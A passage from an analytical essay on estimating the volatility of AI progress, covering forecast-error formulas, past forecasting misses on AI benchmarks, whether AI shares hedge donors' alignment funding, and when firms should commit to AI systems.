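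where v is the measured volatility, m is the number of yearly changes in the record and h is the number of years ahead. The h inside the last bracket comes from future shocks, and h²/m from error in the estimated average. The fraction allows for error in the estimated volatility. The table applies the formula to Dickens's benchmark figures.

| Yearly changes in the record | Measured volatility | Five-year error from shocks alone | Five-year error from the formula | Equivalent per year |
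|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 15.4% | 34% | 38% | 17% |
| 10 | 15.8% | 35% | 49% | 22% |
| 5 | 15.7% | 35% | 70% | 31% |

With only five years of data, the planner should expect errors twice as large as the measured volatility implies. The formula requires more than three yearly changes, so it can't be used on the three yearly gains in the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Farmer and Lafond tested their approach on the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to polystyrene. For each past date, they forecast later costs from the five latest yearly changes, and they compared over 6,000 of these forecasts with the actual costs. The errors fitted the theory well once they allowed for fast years tending to follow fast years. That tendency widens the range further. If growth in successive years had a correlation of 0.4, the 49% in the table would rise to about 62%.

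Yearly growth may also have fat tails, meaning that extreme years are more common than a bell curve implies. Farmer and Lafond found little evidence of this in their forecast errors. But a short record gives forecast errors fat tails even if the shocks follow a bell curve, because the planner may have underestimated the volatility. The chance of an error larger than three standard deviations in either direction is 0.3% when the volatility is known, but about 4% when it is estimated from five years of data.

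Dickens assumed that AI progress follows a log-normal distribution, partly to keep the mathematics simple. He noted that very fast years might be more likely than this distribution implies, in which case very high returns on AI shares might be more likely too. But he doubted that donors could turn the money into alignment research in time if AI improved that quickly.

### Changes of trend

Breaks in the trend add uncertainty that yearly variation around a stable average does not capture. *On the Long Run Volatility of Stocks* reports that Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2011) allowed for such breaks in share returns and found that possible future breaks made returns significantly harder to predict over long periods. Farmer and Lafond also saw clear breaks in their cost data, but these were not frequent or large enough to make the forecasts useless.

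Farmer and Lafond's data offer some support for Dickens's view that anyone who expects further acceleration should use a higher volatility, because technologies that improved faster were also more volatile. Their straight-line fit is

volatility = 2% + 0.76 × average yearly improvement

At the 41% average growth of 2015–2019, this gives a volatility of 33%, about twice what Dickens measured. A curved fit to the same data gives 26%.

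The comparison is loose because it applies a pattern in costs to test scores. Only five of the 53 technologies improved by more than 30% a year in log terms, and their volatilities ranged from 24% for transistors to 83% for DNA sequencing. Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect the pattern in advance. They suggested that faster improvement may amplify fluctuations, or that investors in technology may have to accept more risk to get faster progress.

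Dickens is 75% confident that the true volatility is at most 20%. This is consistent with the 37% figure, which includes both the variation in yearly growth that he was judging and five years of possible error in the average growth rate.

A planner who widens the estimate can easily count a past acceleration twice, because the 15.4% volatility for 1985–2019 already includes one. Without that acceleration, volatility is only about 8%. Starting from 8% and adding 15 points of uncertainty about the average gives 34% a year over five years, compared with 37% when starting from 15%. The starting figure makes little difference because most of the total comes from uncertainty about the average.

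A future surge in volatility could make a hedge very profitable, but Dickens thought this would justify hedging only if volatility rose a lot, and well before AGI arrives, so that donors could still spend the profits on alignment research. That would require AI to take years, rather than days or weeks, to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

### How far forecasts have missed

Published forecasts provide another check because they show what people expected before the results came in. From 2021 to 2023, the researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest to predict benchmark scores. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that results on tests such as MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, were at the far upper end of the forecasts. Superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records on other topics, underestimated progress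 the most.

Forecasters in a 2022 tournament made a similar mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and subject experts among the 169 participants were about equally accurate overall. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* adds that both groups underestimated progress on MATH and two tests of knowledge and reading. Choosing a different kind of forecaster would therefore not have solved the problem.

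Repeated misses in the same direction are a reason to raise the expected average as well as widen the range. More recent forecasts missed in both directions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares predictions by 421 people with results at the end of 2025. The last column below is calculated from those figures and gives each surprise as a difference in logs, using inverse loss for the four tests.

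| Measure | Median forecast | Result | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | +1% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | +38% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% | +75% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 88% | 80.9% | −46% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | +64% |

The surprises on the four tests had a typical size (root mean square) of 48%, about three times Dickens's volatility. But they partly cancelled out, averaging +17%. A 17% surprise in one year is unremarkable if volatility is 15% to 20%. It would also be possible if volatility were much higher, so this average can't determine the volatility.

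Some forecasts missed for reasons that had little to do with the pace of AI. Epoch AI thinks many forecasters underestimated Cybench scores because they expected companies to avoid reporting strong results in cybersecurity. On SWE-bench Verified, the faulty checks that OpenAI later found may have made a score of 88% unattainable.

The revenue forecasters started from an outdated figure of $4.7 billion. If they had used the correct $6.4 billion and assumed it would triple, they would have predicted $19.2 billion, and the surprise would still have been 46%. The forecasters mostly expected rapid progress, and half of them thought machines would outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

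The AI Futures Project's forecasts have been wrong in both directions. Kokotajlo reports that events were moving about 65% as fast as in *AI 2027*, the group's 2025 scenario of very rapid AI development. But coding progressed faster over the following months than the group expected, and he and his colleague Eli Lifland revised their forecasts to have top-expert-level AI arrive about a year and a half sooner.

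### A wider estimate does not always favour a hedge

These misses justify planning for a wide range of outcomes. But using the wider volatility in the hedging calculation without also changing the correlation is a mistake.

Write AI progress as g + e, where e is extra uncertainty that has nothing to do with the asset's return, r. Then

Cov(r, g + e) = Cov(r, g)

The extra uncertainty raises the volatility of AI progress and lowers its correlation with the asset in the same proportion, so the product of the two stays the same, and so does the benefit of the hedge. The table shows this for an asset with 30% volatility.

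| Estimate | Volatility of AI progress | Correlation | Product | Hedge benefit per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15% | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.9 points |
| Widened, with the correlation adjusted | 37% | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.9 points |
| Widened, with the correlation held fixed | 37% | 0.20 | 0.07 | 2.2 points |

In Dickens's comparison, the product must exceed about 0.043 for AI shares to beat the global market portfolio. With the original estimate, AI shares are 0.4 points a year behind. Widening the estimate while holding the correlation fixed would put them 0.9 points ahead, even though the donor has learned nothing new about how the shares behave.

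### When investors share the uncertainty

Uncertainty about average growth may be related to share returns, however. It depends on who is uncertain.

Suppose investors have a good estimate of average AI growth and only the donor lacks one. Share prices already reflect the investors' estimate, so they won't rise when the donor learns it. The donor's uncertainty is then unrelated to returns and gives the donor no reason to hedge.

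If investors are as unsure about average growth as the donor is, everyone learns about it at the same time. Evidence of faster growth could then raise the price of AI shares over several years, and the shares would protect the donor against an error in the estimated average. The 75% error over five years is equivalent to 34% a year, so the product rises by 0.34 multiplied by the correlation between five-year returns and the average growth that investors discover. The table starts from 0.026, the product for averaged benchmark scores.

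| Correlation of AI shares with newly discovered average growth | Total product |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.026 |
| 0.05 | 0.043 |
| 0.1 | 0.060 |
| 0.2 | 0.093 |

A correlation of only 0.05 would bring the hedge to the threshold. A donor with a risk aversion of 1.1 instead of 2 would need a correlation of about 0.17. These figures are approximate because Dickens's model describes small changes over short periods, and a 75% error is large.

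A donor can't easily estimate this correlation. Dickens's data on semiconductor shares cover fewer than three separate five-year periods, and Andrews and Farboodi's test of Nvidia's shares was too weak to settle the question. The correlation could also be negative if faster progress makes AI cheap and eliminates its sellers' profits. A donor who wants to hedge because average growth is uncertain therefore has to argue that investors are uncertain too, and that the companies in the basket would profit from faster growth.

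### Estimating the product from one series

Random measurement error cancels out of the product, as unrelated uncertainty does, if the donor takes both numbers from the same series. The table does this for semiconductor shares and the S&P 500, using Dickens's correlations. The intervals allow for sampling error in the correlation but not in the volatility.

| Measure of AI progress | Product for semiconductors | 95% interval | Product for the S&P 500 |
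|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged benchmark scores | 0.026 | −0.06 to 0.10 | 0.023 |
| Training compute | 0.024 | −0.03 to 0.06 | 0.015 |
| Parameters | 0.049 | −0.02 to 0.08 | 0.047 |

Parameters are the only measure that passes the threshold of 0.043, and the S&P 500 does almost as well on it. When every investment is scaled to the same volatility, semiconductors lead the S&P 500 by at most 0.01 on any of the three measures. The test is slightly strict because the global market portfolio also contains bonds and should follow AI progress less closely than the S&P 500.

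All three intervals include both zero and the threshold, so the data are compatible with a useful hedge, a useless one, and one that loses money when AI speeds up.

### A firm deciding when to commit

A company that is considering a large AI system faces a different decision, because it can't get its money back if the system becomes outdated. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can install a system now, run a small pilot, or wait. The numbers in the model are illustrative. Tewari works for an investment firm that specialises in AI.

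Uncertainty makes waiting more valuable because a firm that waits can install the system if AI turns out well and avoid the cost if it does not. This holds even if AI progress is uncorrelated with any investment. A donor can sell AI shares on any trading day, so buying them does not give up an option in the same way.

The firm's decision also depends on average growth, and faster expected progress can be a reason to delay installation. Suppose today's AI is worth 1, and a system installed now would capture only 20% of later improvements. If the expected future value of AI rises from 1.8 to 2.4, the value of installing now rises from −0.10 to 0.02. The value of a pilot rises from 0.12 to 0.73, because the firm learns how to use AI without committing to a system that will soon be outdated.

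Tewari also gives a version in which the firm can commit at any time. The benefits of the system must be worth at least

β/(β − 1)

times its cost before the firm should commit. Here β is the positive solution of

½σ²β(β − 1) + μβ − r = 0

where σ is the volatility of the system's yearly benefits, μ is their average growth and r is the discount rate, which lowers the value of later income. The table uses a discount rate of 8% and growth of 3%. At 15% volatility, for example, β is 1.96, and 1.96/0.96 gives a required ratio of about 2.0.

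| Volatility | Required ratio of value to cost |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.6 |
| 5% | 1.7 |
| 15% | 2.0 |
| 20% | 2.3 |
| 37% | 3.5 |

The hurdle rises gradually, so a better volatility estimate changes the decision only for a project whose ratio lies between the old hurdle and the new one. The donor's next dollar, by contrast, goes entirely to one investment or the other, and the choice changes at a single threshold. The 37% row is only a rough guide, because the model assumes the firm knows the average growth rate.

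Benchmark growth can't be used in this formula, which requires growth below the discount rate, here 8%. Inverse loss grew by an average of 41% a year in 2015–2019. If a system's income grew that fast forever, each year's income would be worth about 39% more today than the previous year's, so the total would be infinite. Waiting would also always look better than committing.

The firm needs the growth and volatility of its own income from the system, and that income may rise much more slowly than test scores. For instance, if income is proportional to inverse loss raised to a power of about 0.074, 41% growth in inverse loss becomes 3% growth in income. Volatility shrinks by the same factor, from 15.7% to about 1.2%, and the required ratio is then 1.6. A firm that chose the 15% row based on benchmark volatility would be combining 3% growth in income with the volatility of a different quantity.

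### Reporting a range

A planner can make an estimate useful for several kinds of decision by reporting its parts separately:

1. Name the measure, the scale and the years, and give the volatility with its sampling interval. For averaged benchmark scores in 2010–2019, measured by inverse loss, this is 15.8%, with an interval of 11% to 29%.
2. Give the uncertainty about average growth as a separate number, say whether it comes from data or judgement, and state how many years ahead the plan looks. For example, 15 points of uncertainty, chosen by judgement, gives a total of about 37% a year over five years. Check that the original volatility does not already include the same change of trend.
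3. For a hedge, report the product of correlation and volatility from one series, with its interval. For semiconductor shares and averaged benchmark scores, the product is 0.026, and the interval runs from −0.06 to 0.10.
4. Say how much of the uncertainty about average growth investors are likely to share, and show the product for several answers, including none.
5. Calculate the threshold for the donor's own portfolio, borrowing costs and risk aversion. The figure of 0.043 applies only to Dickens's example with a risk aversion of 2.
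6. Record the forecast and compare it with the result each year, using the same edition of the benchmark. If growth falls outside the one-standard-deviation range much more often than one year in three, widen the range. If it keeps missing on the same side, change the average.
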